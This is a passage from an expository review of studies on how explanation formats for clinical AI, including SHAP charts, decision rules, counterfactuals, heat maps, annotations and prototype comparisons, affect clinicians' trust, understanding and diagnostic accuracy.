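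The reported averages and standard deviations imply that roughly three quarters of participants identified only one of these two patients, roughly a quarter identified both, and hardly anyone missed both. Gomez and colleagues had excluded people who never identified a strep case, but this removed five at most. We would expect this pattern if one patient was easy to diagnose and the other misleading, and the researchers did deliberately vary how misleading the cases were. If so, the tie on sensitivity depends heavily on one patient whom most people in all three groups misdiagnosed, and the formats might have differed with another misleading photograph.

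It also means most participants rejected a correct "positive" from the AI at least once. None of the formats came close to eliminating under-reliance.

### Trust and further tests

Participants agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score but said they trusted it less. The difference in trust was significant with performance figures and feature contributions. Gomez and colleagues attribute the lower trust to familiarity, since the Centor score is well known and professional bodies endorse it. Part of the difference in agreement comes from comparing a definite answer with a low percentage.

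The lower trust may have led participants to send more patients without strep for a test. They sent about half of these patients when shown performance figures or feature contributions, compared with 30% when they used the score. Each of these tests means a trip that telehealth might have saved. The participants' caution seems reasonable, though, because the AI was new to them and they had no way to check its answers.

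Compared with the Centor score, similar cases significantly lowered self-rated understanding but not trust, and feature contributions significantly lowered trust but not self-rated understanding. Gomez and colleagues found no significant differences between the three AI formats in trust, understanding or the share of patients sent for a test. Their conclusion that similar cases were more trustworthy but harder to understand therefore goes further than their data. They report no decision times, so their study doesn't show whether four photographs take longer to use than four bars.

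### Accuracy figures for similar cases

Clinicians ask for performance figures. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor wanted to know "what's the sensitivity, what's the specificity" before trusting the tool, and another found its high sensitivity reassuring.

Some of these figures depend on the patients as well as on the AI. Suppose an AI identifies 85% of patients with strep and correctly clears 95% of those without it. If 30% of a clinic's sore-throat patients have strep, a positive answer is right 88% of the time. If only 10% have it, a positive answer is right 65% of the time, because there are more patients without strep who could be wrongly flagged. Even a figure calculated for the right clinic is an average, so a doctor can't use it to decide which of today's answers to doubt.

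An alternative is to show how accurate the AI has been on patients like the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for clinical systems and calls it a localized reliability signal. It cites a study of 272 participants in which showing the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, but showing its accuracy on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

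The participants weren't clinicians. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to be an earlier report of the same study, since it has the same number of participants and four of the same authors. Its participants were American adults, recruited online, who used a short table of facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, to guess whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice guesses, each participant made 40 for a bonus payment. The AI was right on 32 of those 40.

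One group had no AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with its overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in that answer, or its accuracy on similar people. The last figure came from a second model, a decision tree trained to predict where the first would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups of similar people, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about the relevant group (82.5%, for example) as well as its overall accuracy.

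The table gives each group's score and its odds of following the AI's advice, relative to people who saw the answer alone. Odds are the chance of following the advice divided by the chance of rejecting it. An odds value of 2 means the group's odds were twice those of people who saw the answer alone.

| Shown to participants | Correct guesses | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, high figure shown | Odds of following wrong advice, low figure shown |
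|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3* | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1* | 2.8* | 0.6* |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2* | 1.9* | 0.6* |

An asterisk (\*) marks a statistically significant difference from the answer alone. "High" and "low" refer to the confidence and similar-people figures. The overall accuracy shown was always 80%.

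Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people somewhat more likely to follow its advice, by a similar estimated amount whether the advice was right or wrong, and their scores barely changed. The performance figures in the strep experiment could have had a similar effect, because they were also the same for every case. However, Behzad and colleagues told participants after every guess whether it was correct, so people could learn how good the AI was. Clinicians rarely get such prompt feedback, so a stated accuracy might be more useful to them.

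Figures that varied from case to case helped people choose when to follow the AI. Both groups that saw them scored significantly higher than the group without an AI. The evidence that these figures helped more than the AI's answer alone is weaker. Showing the AI's accuracy on similar people raised scores by 2.5 percentage points over the answer alone, which could easily be chance with about 55 people in each group. It also did no better than showing an ordinary confidence score, and participants who saw it didn't report understanding the AI any better.

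When the advice was wrong but confident, showing accuracy on similar people nearly doubled the odds that participants would follow it, compared with showing the answer alone. Showing confidence scores nearly tripled those odds. Accuracy on similar people therefore looks better only when compared with confidence scores, and the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant.

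The design made this outcome likely, because Behzad and colleagues selected cases in which the two figures were both above 80% or both below it. Both were above 80% for four of the AI's eight errors, so accuracy on similar people was misleading in the cases where *Beyond Confidence Scores* describes it as most valuable. For the other four errors, it was below 80% and worked as a warning.

A hospital displaying such a figure would also have to decide how similar the past patients should be to the current one. A narrower group resembles the current patient more closely but contains fewer people. If the AI was right about 8 of 10 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. If it was right about 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, but finding 100 patients may mean including some who differ from the current one in important ways.

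## Hospital admission: feature charts, decision rules and counterfactuals

A bar chart gives each input a single number, so it can't show, for example, that a high blood test result matters only in older patients. A decision rule can show this combination, and a counterfactual shows what would have produced a different answer. Researchers have compared both with feature attribution, mostly by asking clinicians to rate the explanations.

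Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, about AI predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed or could go home. Five clinicians specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The AI used each patient's age, sex, breathing problems, other illnesses, two blood tests and five features of a chest X-ray. Each clinician judged ten of 50 real cases from the same hospital, and each case went to one clinician from each specialty.

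Every case came with three explanations, covering two models. One model was a Bayesian network, which a clinician can in principle inspect directly. The other combined many small decision trees and was too complicated to read, so the researchers explained it with a SHAP chart and with AraucanaXAI, a method that builds a single decision tree for each patient.

### How the tree and the network reach a conclusion

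AraucanaXAI works in four steps.

1. It finds past patients who resemble the current one and generates artificial patients similar to them, to have enough cases to learn from.
2. It runs the complicated model on all of these patients and records whether the answer is "hospital" or "home".
3. It grows a decision tree that reproduces those answers, choosing at each point the question that best separates "hospital" from "home".
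4. It follows the current patient's path through the tree and shows the path, which a clinician can read as a rule.

A hypothetical 74-year-old patient has no respiratory failure and a C-reactive protein (CRP, a blood marker of inflammation) of 80 mg/L. The tree might branch on respiratory failure (no), CRP above 60 mg/L (yes) and age over 70 (yes), and end at "hospital". A 65-year-old with the same results might end at "home".

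This tree approximates the model only for patients like this one. In two of the 50 cases, the tree's prediction was the opposite of the model's. The SHAP charts matched the model every time because the contributions they show add up to its output.

A Bayesian network needs no imitation because the network is the model. It is usually drawn as a diagram with a box for each variable and arrows between variables that depend directly on each other. Each box has a table of probabilities, and the network combines them using Bayes' theorem. Suppose that 40% of patients need a hospital bed, and that CRP is high in 70% of those who need one and 20% of those who don't. For a patient with high CRP, the probability of needing a bed is:

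(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 70%

Now suppose the X-ray shows cloudy areas in the lungs, which appear in 60% of patients who need a bed and 30% of those who don't. The probability rises to (0.28 × 0.6) / (0.28 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.3), or about 82%. If the CRP result isn't back yet, the network can leave it out and use the X-ray alone, which gives 57%.

The second calculation assumes that CRP and cloudy lungs are unrelated among patients with the same need for a bed. If they tend to occur together among these patients, the diagram needs another arrow and a larger table, or the network will count much of the same evidence twice. A diagram with about two dozen variables would have many arrows for a clinician to follow.

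### What the Pavia clinicians preferred

The clinicians watched a training video and then rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on whether it was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision, which Bergomi and colleagues call actionability. SHAP scored highest on both, the tree came second, and the Bayesian network, the only explanation that showed the actual workings of its model, came last. Orłowska (2024) reports in a thesis on the same survey, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, that SHAP also took the least mental effort. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the video may not have prepared the clinicians well enough to read the network.

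For each case, the clinicians also picked the most suitable explanation. The infectious disease specialists picked SHAP 72% of the time. The emergency doctors picked it 44% of the time and the tree 36%. Clinicians with at least ten years' experience were also almost evenly split, at 48% for SHAP and 44% for the tree. An emergency doctor and an infectious disease specialist talked through the cases aloud, and each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a tree. The emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

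Each specialty's percentages come from 50 choices made by only five clinicians, so one clinician with a strong preference for flowcharts could account for much of the gap. Ratings of SHAP and the tree didn't differ detectably by specialty or experience, although ratings of the network did. When two clinicians rated the same explanation of the same case, their agreement never reached a moderate level.

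Clinicians tended to rate explanations as more actionable when they found them easier to understand. The exception was the emergency doctors' ratings of the tree, where the correlation was only 0.17 and could be due to chance. Some of these doctors may have understood the tree without finding that it helped them decide.

### Counterfactual explanations

For a patient with inputs x and a model f, a counterfactual explanation is the nearest set of inputs x′ that changes the output:

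minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d is a distance measure that the developer must choose. Suppose a simple model adds a tenth of the patient's age, a twentieth of the CRP level and 3 points for breathlessness, and advises admission when the total is 12 or more. A breathless 70-year-old with a CRP of 80 scores 7 + 4 + 3 = 14. Any one of three changes would bring the score below 12.

| Change | Distance |
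|---|---|
| CRP just under 40 instead of 80 | 40 / 50 = 0.8 |
| No breathlessness | 1 |
| Age just under 50 instead of 70 | 20 / 15 = 1.3 |

The distances for CRP and age are divided by how much each typically varies between patients, taken here as 50 mg/L for CRP and 15 years for age. CRP gives the nearest counterfactual: "if CRP had been below 40, the model would have advised sending the patient home." If CRP typically varied by only 30 mg/L, its distance would be 1.3, and the explanation would mention breathlessness instead.

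A counterfactual can show that a case is borderline. If a CRP of 39 instead of 41 would have changed the advice, it may be worth repeating the test. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* points out that a counterfactual also explains why the system reached one decision rather than another.

Some of the changes a counterfactual describes are impossible, since a 70-year-old can't become 50. Others would change the model's prediction but may not help the patient, because a counterfactual, like a SHAP value, describes the model rather than the disease.

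Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, give a counterfactual that would be dangerous as a treatment plan. Their model predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. To find a counterfactual, their software replaces as few of the patient's measurements as it can with those of other patients to bring the predicted risk out of the top 5%. For one patient, the counterfactual had a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. If a nurse turned down the oxygen, the predicted risk might well fall, because patients who get less oxygen are usually less ill, but this patient could suffocate.

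The model has learned P(deterioration | low oxygen delivery), the risk among patients who happen to be receiving little oxygen. A clinician choosing a treatment needs P(deterioration | do(low oxygen delivery)), the risk if someone sets the oxygen to that level. The "do" notation comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. The two probabilities can differ greatly, and a search for the nearest x′ uses only the first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds that a counterfactual may have little clinical use if it requires an implausible or excessive change. Borrowing measurements from real patients only partly prevents this, because individually realistic measurements may form an unrealistic combination.

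### How clinicians and patients rated counterfactuals

Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians five artificial high-risk cases based on real patients. Each case came with a feature attribution chart, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order. The rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in the high-risk group, whatever the other measurements. One rule combined raised lactate, fast breathing, a fast heart rate and any extra oxygen. Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five features that best indicated the patient's risk, and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

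| | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features re-ranked per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Feature attribution did significantly better than both alternatives on all four measures. The differences were small, though, and those in trust and understanding were no longer significant when participants rated each type in general at the end. The ranking task also suited feature attribution, because the chart always included the model's own top five features. Counterfactuals showed three to five features and didn't show which mattered most. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see more than one type together.

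This fits with Haas and colleagues' interviews, in which most participants ranked SHAP ahead of counterfactuals. Patients may feel differently. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 news report, describes a study in which physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal explanations, which name what caused something, and mechanistic ones, which describe the process. The patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. One possible reason is that a patient who has just been told to stay in hospital wants to know what would have to be different to go home, whereas a physician already has a fair idea.

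The shared preference for causal explanations is a problem for developers. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue that many people who want explanations want causal ones, and that current methods often can't provide them. Counterfactuals sound causal, so patients who find them satisfying could easily take them as advice about their health.

### Asking questions in a chat

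Clinicians who want several types of explanation need a way to find the right one. Dashboards put them side by side in tabs and panels. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared a dashboard with a chat interface for the same heart disease prediction model. Both offered SHAP values, counterfactuals and a way to change an input and see how the prediction changed. In the chat, a language model identified which of these the user was asking for. Separate software then calculated and displayed the result, so the language model could not misreport it.

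Ten people with backgrounds in healthcare or public health took part, but the researchers discarded five questionnaires that showed signs of AI-written answers or other cheating. The remaining five participants used both interfaces, with different patients. When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. Two said they weren't sure which kind of importance was meant. The dashboard showed local and global importance in neighbouring panels, so clearer labels might have solved much of the problem without a chat.

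Participants typically rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and understanding of the system, but the median difference in trust was zero. Five people are too few to rule out an effect on trust in either direction. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces the same throughout. The chat also misled one participant, who named the language model running the chat when asked to describe the model making the predictions. Someone who believes that a chatbot is diagnosing heart disease will trust or distrust the system for the wrong reasons. All three participants who gave interviews wanted the chat and the dashboard combined.

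### Liking a format and deciding well with it

The Pavia clinicians also said whether they agreed with the AI's prediction in each case. They agreed 86% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that only half of the predictions were correct. Even if the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions they saw, they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. They knew that some predictions were wrong, but not which. The two clinicians who had expressed scepticism about AI agreed 90% of the time, and agreement tended to rise with years of experience.

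This looks like serious over-reliance, though it may be less serious than it looks. "Correct" means matching what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic, and those decisions may sometimes have been wrong. The two clinicians who talked through their cases seemed to find the wrongly predicted ones much harder, so many may have been borderline. Each clinician also saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have built up confidence in the AI. Nobody recorded what the clinicians would have decided alone, so some of them may have agreed with the AI without relying on it.

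The 86% also cannot be broken down by format, because the clinicians gave one answer after seeing all three. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that SHAP, the clinicians' favourite format, might encourage over-reliance because it is easy to use, and that the tree might reduce over-reliance because it takes more effort. Testing this would require clinicians to make a separate decision before and after each explanation, which the researchers recommend for future studies.

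Trust ratings can't replace such a test. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 descriptions of clinical AI systems. Explainability affected the ratings about six times as much as stated accuracy did (0.63 compared with 0.10). A hospital that let its staff choose between two systems on trust alone could easily end up with the less accurate one.

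## Heat maps on scans: brain tumour grading and respiratory failure

Heat maps are the form that feature attribution takes for images. Researchers have tested them more strictly than the explanations of hospital admission advice, by comparing clinicians' decisions when they saw only the AI's answer with their decisions when they also saw a heat map. In two of the main experiments, the heat map added little.

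### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), introduced by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues in 2017, is one of the best-known methods. It explains convolutional neural networks, models that pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the detector's pattern appears. The rest of the network turns these maps into a score for each possible diagnosis.

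To explain a chest X-ray's score for pneumonia, Grad-CAM takes four steps.

1. For every square of every feature map, it calculates a gradient, which is how fast the pneumonia score would change if the number in that square rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients across each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, square by square.
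4. It replaces negative totals with zero, then stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours it.

In symbols:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Here y is the pneumonia score, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, Z is the number of squares in the grid, and αₖ is the weight of map k. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps with four squares each. The first responds to cloudy texture and the second to sharply outlined blood vessels, which suggest clear lung. Each map's weight is the average of its gradients. The first map's gradients are 1, 3, 2 and 2, so its weight is 2. The second map's gradients average −1, so its weight is −1.

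| Square | Cloudy texture | Sharp vessels | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Only the top left square is bright on the heat map. The clinician can't tell from it what produced the 6, because a detector for rib edges or for a hospital's printed marker could have given the same number. This is the mathematical reason for Nicolson and colleagues' point that a heat map shows where a model was sensitive but not what it picked up. The software couldn't add a label, because the detectors in a real network, often hundreds of them, don't have names like "cloudy texture".

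The last step also hides evidence against the diagnosis. The bottom left square contains some cloudiness and some sharp vessels, which cancel out, and the top right square contains only evidence against pneumonia. On the heat map, both look the same as a square in which the network found nothing.

The heat map is also blurry. If the last layer has a 7 by 7 grid and the image is 224 pixels wide, each grid square covers 32 by 32 pixels. A small abnormality can therefore appear as a large smudge that includes the healthy tissue around it.

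### Tests of the maps themselves

A heat map can look convincing without reflecting anything the model has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. If a map explains what the network learned, this should change it drastically. Some methods still produced nearly the same map, because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects in the image. Grad-CAM passed the test because its maps changed.

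Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can easily score well on this kind of test, and argued against using it as the main way to choose between methods. The test can rule out some bad methods, but a map that changes when the network changes may still be wrong.

Other researchers checked whether the bright areas fell on the abnormality. Nishanth Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They ran four tests, which covered finding the abnormality, sensitivity to randomised settings, whether a retrained model gave a similar map, and whether a differently built model did. Every method failed at least one test, and all eight were worse at finding the abnormality than networks trained to locate it. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that a team from Stanford and New York University then compared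 seven methods, including Grad-CAM, on three common networks. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities best, but all seven did worse than radiologists, especially when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape.

A heat map may score poorly on locating abnormalities because it misrepresents the model, or because it correctly shows that the model is using something other than the abnormality. In the second case, a clinician who noticed this would have good reason to distrust the prediction.

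Some critics want to stop explaining opaque models after the fact. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that a completely faithful explanation of such a model would make the model transparent, so any simplified explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts verify and certify how well a system performs. Their argument means that a heat map must leave something out, but a partial picture could still be enough to catch some errors. Experiments with clinicians can test whether it is.

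### Grading brain tumours

Gliomas are brain tumours that doctors grade by how aggressive they are. The most aggressive, grade IV, is glioblastoma. Telling it from a grade II or III tumour on a scan helps a surgeon choose between aggressive surgery, a biopsy and watchful waiting.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to make this distinction on 25 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. The neurosurgeons first saw figures for the AI's past performance. For each scan they gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and answered again, then saw a heat map and gave a final answer. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans (88%).

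The heat maps came from SmoothGrad rather than Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad calculates how sensitive the model's score is to each pixel (or each small cube, in a three-dimensional scan), repeats this on many copies of the scan with random noise added, and averages the results. Jin and colleagues compared 16 methods and chose this one because it reflected the model's decision process most accurately. The experiment is therefore a fairly generous test of heat maps, because the researchers had already tried to rule out maps that misrepresented the model.

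The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction (p = 0.002) and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant (p = 0.35) and equals about one extra correct scan for every five neurosurgeons. Neither form of help reliably raised their accuracy above the AI's own 88%.

Jin and colleagues also counted how decisions changed, which makes it possible to separate right advice from wrong advice.

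| Decisions, out of 759 | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| AI right, doctor wrong | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| AI wrong, doctor right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| AI wrong, doctor wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

The AI's prediction alone led the neurosurgeons to correct 36 wrong answers and change 8 correct ones to wrong ones. They also kept 58 wrong answers when the AI was right, so they failed to follow correct predictions much more often than they switched to incorrect ones.

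The heat map led neurosurgeons to change only 13 more answers, nine of them correctly. In six cases they switched to a correct AI answer, and in two to a wrong one. In three cases, a neurosurgeon who had agreed with a wrong AI prediction dropped it after seeing the map, which is what a safety check should achieve, but in two cases a neurosurgeon dropped a correct answer that matched the AI's. Where the AI was wrong, the number of wrong final answers fell from 47 to 46.

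Jin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any description of the highlighted tissue or any reason why it pointed to one grade rather than the other. Neurosurgeons they interviewed did find the maps useful for locating features that are easy to miss, and for cross-checking the AI when they disagreed with it. But one wondered whether a bright region was meant to be central necrosis (dead tissue in the middle of the tumour), then noticed that a larger area of necrosis was not highlighted, and concluded, "I don't know, it's just confusing." Another wanted to know why areas outside the tumour were bright.

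A neurosurgeon might instead judge a prediction by whether the map highlights sensible places, but this could mislead. Participants rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10, and in two published examples the map for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.7 while the map for a correct one averaged 3.1. Jin and colleagues picked their examples to show such contrasts and have doubts about the official diagnosis for the scan with the incorrect prediction, so these cases don't establish how often plausible maps mislead. Ratings also varied widely between neurosurgeons for every map in the study.

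The small effect may have other causes. The neurosurgeons had already answered twice before they saw the map and, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The AI was also wrong on only three of the scans, so the experiment could show little about how heat maps affect error detection, and the result may have depended on which three they were.

When asked before each map appeared whether they wanted to see it, 23 of the 35 neurosurgeons said yes for fewer than three scans in ten. The neurosurgeons were more likely to say yes when they disagreed with the AI. Their trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its performance figures, and was 6.6 after they had used the predictions and maps on all 25 scans.

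In the small mammography study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists took more interest in the heat map, often looking at it before the AI's suggestion, but the size of their errors didn't differ significantly between the experimental groups. They were right 78% of the time when they consulted a correct suggestion and wrong 72% of the time when they consulted an incorrect one. In a skin disease experiment described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

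### Biased models for respiratory failure

The glioma model made ordinary mistakes, but a model can also make systematic ones because it has learned a shortcut. An explanation ought to be most useful in that case. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this by building models with shortcuts in them. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment for the university in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

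In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can all cause it, and each needs different treatment. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician saw nine patients, and that accuracy was the share of all assessments of the three conditions that were correct.

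For some patients, the clinicians also saw an AI model's estimate of how likely each condition was. Some estimates came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the chest X-ray with each estimate and 231 to see the estimate alone.

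Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from that baseline.

| | Estimate alone | Estimate and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The standard model improved clinicians' accuracy slightly, and the biased models reduced it a lot. According to the trial's registration, copied on MedPath, the researchers hypothesised that heat maps would let clinicians recover part of the accuracy they lost to biased models. Estimated accuracy with the biased models was about two points higher when heat maps were shown, but this difference is too small to be good evidence that the maps helped, and most of the lost accuracy was not recovered.

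A model might be sound for most of a hospital's patients but biased for one group. If its overall effect were the average of the table's effects across patients, the model would do more harm than good once the biased group made up about a fifth of patients when used without heat maps, or a third when used with them. The difference between these thresholds could be due to chance, but both are low enough to matter in a hospital where many patients are over 80.

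### Why the maps did not expose the bias

The heat maps did show signs of the bias. On an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map highlighted parts of the lung that Michigan Engineering describes as clinically relevant, while the biased model's map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in people over 80.

To use that clue, a clinician looking at an 82-year-old's X-ray would have to notice that the colour lies over bone. She would then have to work out that the model was responding to the bone's density rather than to the lung behind it, that low density was a proxy for age, and that age was driving the pneumonia estimate. The map shows only the location, and every later step also allows a less worrying interpretation. For instance, ribs cross the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a blurry patch over a rib also covers lung. Jabbour told Malcom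 and Smith that clinicians have to understand "what the explanation is communicating" as well as the explanation itself.

Some shortcuts would be even harder to see. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of a model that assigns women a lower risk of heart failure because it learned from data in which doctors underdiagnosed the condition in women. Signs of a patient's sex are spread across much of a chest X-ray, so a clinician would not see a single bright patch showing that the model was using sex.

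To expose the problem in the 80-year-old's case, an explanation would have to name what the model was using, such as "low bone density" or "apparent age", instead of colouring an area. It would also have to show how much this affected the estimate. If the estimate for pneumonia would fall from 85% to 30% (invented numbers) for a 60-year-old with the same lungs, a clinician could see that something was wrong. Age does affect the risk of pneumonia, so its use alone isn't alarming. The clinician needs to know that the model gives it far more weight than the medical evidence supports.

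A concept-based explanation could name the factor, and a counterfactual could show the size of its effect. Neither would easily show that the same thing happens to every patient over 80, because both explain one prediction at a time. A table of the model's estimates and error rates by age group would show this more directly, and the hospital could check it before installing the software instead of relying on a busy clinician to notice the pattern at the bedside.

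### Marking a bleed on a brain scan

The best evidence for highlighting parts of a scan comes from a study of intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) first reported the study in a preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in 2026. Yesil (2026) summarises the published version in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*.

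The 125 participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices, who were either physicians from other specialties or medical trainees. They reviewed 50 computed tomography (CT) scans of the head in three sessions and decided each time whether the patient had a haemorrhage. In one session they had no AI, in another they saw the AI's answer, and in the other they saw its answer with annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

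Gaube and colleagues found that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved both performance and confidence, particularly in the more difficult cases with a haemorrhage. Correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A clinician who would be right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time.

However, the 1.84 figure compares annotated advice with no AI. Some of that gain, possibly most of it, may have come from the AI's answer, as it did in the glioma experiment. The figure also covers only correct advice, so it doesn't measure whether annotations made wrong advice more persuasive. Participants, especially the novices, rated annotated advice as more useful than plain advice, but the neurosurgeons' experience shows that clinicians can find a picture useful without making much better decisions.

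Rejecting correct advice did more harm in this study than accepting wrong advice, partly because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. The neurosurgeons, whose AI was right even more often, showed the same pattern. An explanation that mainly encourages agreement will tend to look good when the AI is usually right, but it would look much worse with the biased models from Michigan.

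Annotations might still work better than heat maps because clinicians can check them against the scan. A heat map shows which pixels affected the model's score, which clinicians cannot verify by looking at the scan. An annotation marks a finding in the patient, such as blood, and a radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether it is blood, a calcium deposit or a scanner artefact. Novak (2026) describes a commercial example called qER, which lists the abnormalities it finds on a head CT and marks them on the relevant slices.

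Annotations take more work to produce than heat maps. Software that marks abnormalities usually learns from scans on which experts have outlined them, while Grad-CAM can produce heat maps from a network trained only on scans labelled with a diagnosis. The experts' outlines help explain why the networks trained to locate abnormalities beat all eight heat map methods in Arun and colleagues' tests.

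The benefit of marking a location also depends on the task. Once someone points out a small bleed, a clinician who can recognise blood on a CT scan has almost finished the diagnosis. A neurosurgeon grading a glioma can usually already see where the tumour is, and the difficulty is in working out what kind it is. Even a perfect outline wouldn't show this, so Jin and colleagues suggest combining the location with a written description of the features. The benefit may also depend on who is reading the scan. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that marking chest radiographs helped doctors who weren't radiologists.

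Annotations don't help clinicians notice a haemorrhage that the AI has missed, because the AI marks only what it finds. If qER finds none of its target abnormalities, for example, it reports that it found none, and the clinician has to search the whole scan to discover the error. Checking the marks also takes time. Correct annotated advice shortened reading by an average of 1.8 seconds compared with no AI, a difference that could have been due to chance.

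## Comparison with earlier images: fetal age and chest radiographs

With a heat map, the clinician has to guess what the model found in the bright area. A part-prototype model highlights part of the new scan and shows it beside a similar part of an earlier scan whose diagnosis or fetal age is known, so the clinician can compare the two.

### How a part-prototype model reaches an estimate

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the model that started this line of work. ProtoPNet classifies an image in four steps.

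1. A convolutional network divides the image into a grid of patches, 7 by 7 for example, and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every patch with each of its prototypes. A prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of one training image.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity of the best-matching patch.
4. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each possible answer. The highest score wins.

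The similarity depends on the distance d between the two lists of numbers:

similarity = log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Similarity is high for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

Suppose a model is choosing between two age ranges for a fetus and has three prototypes. The numbers are invented, and ε is 0.0001.

| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Weight for 28–30 weeks | Weight for 30–32 weeks |
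|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from scan A | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
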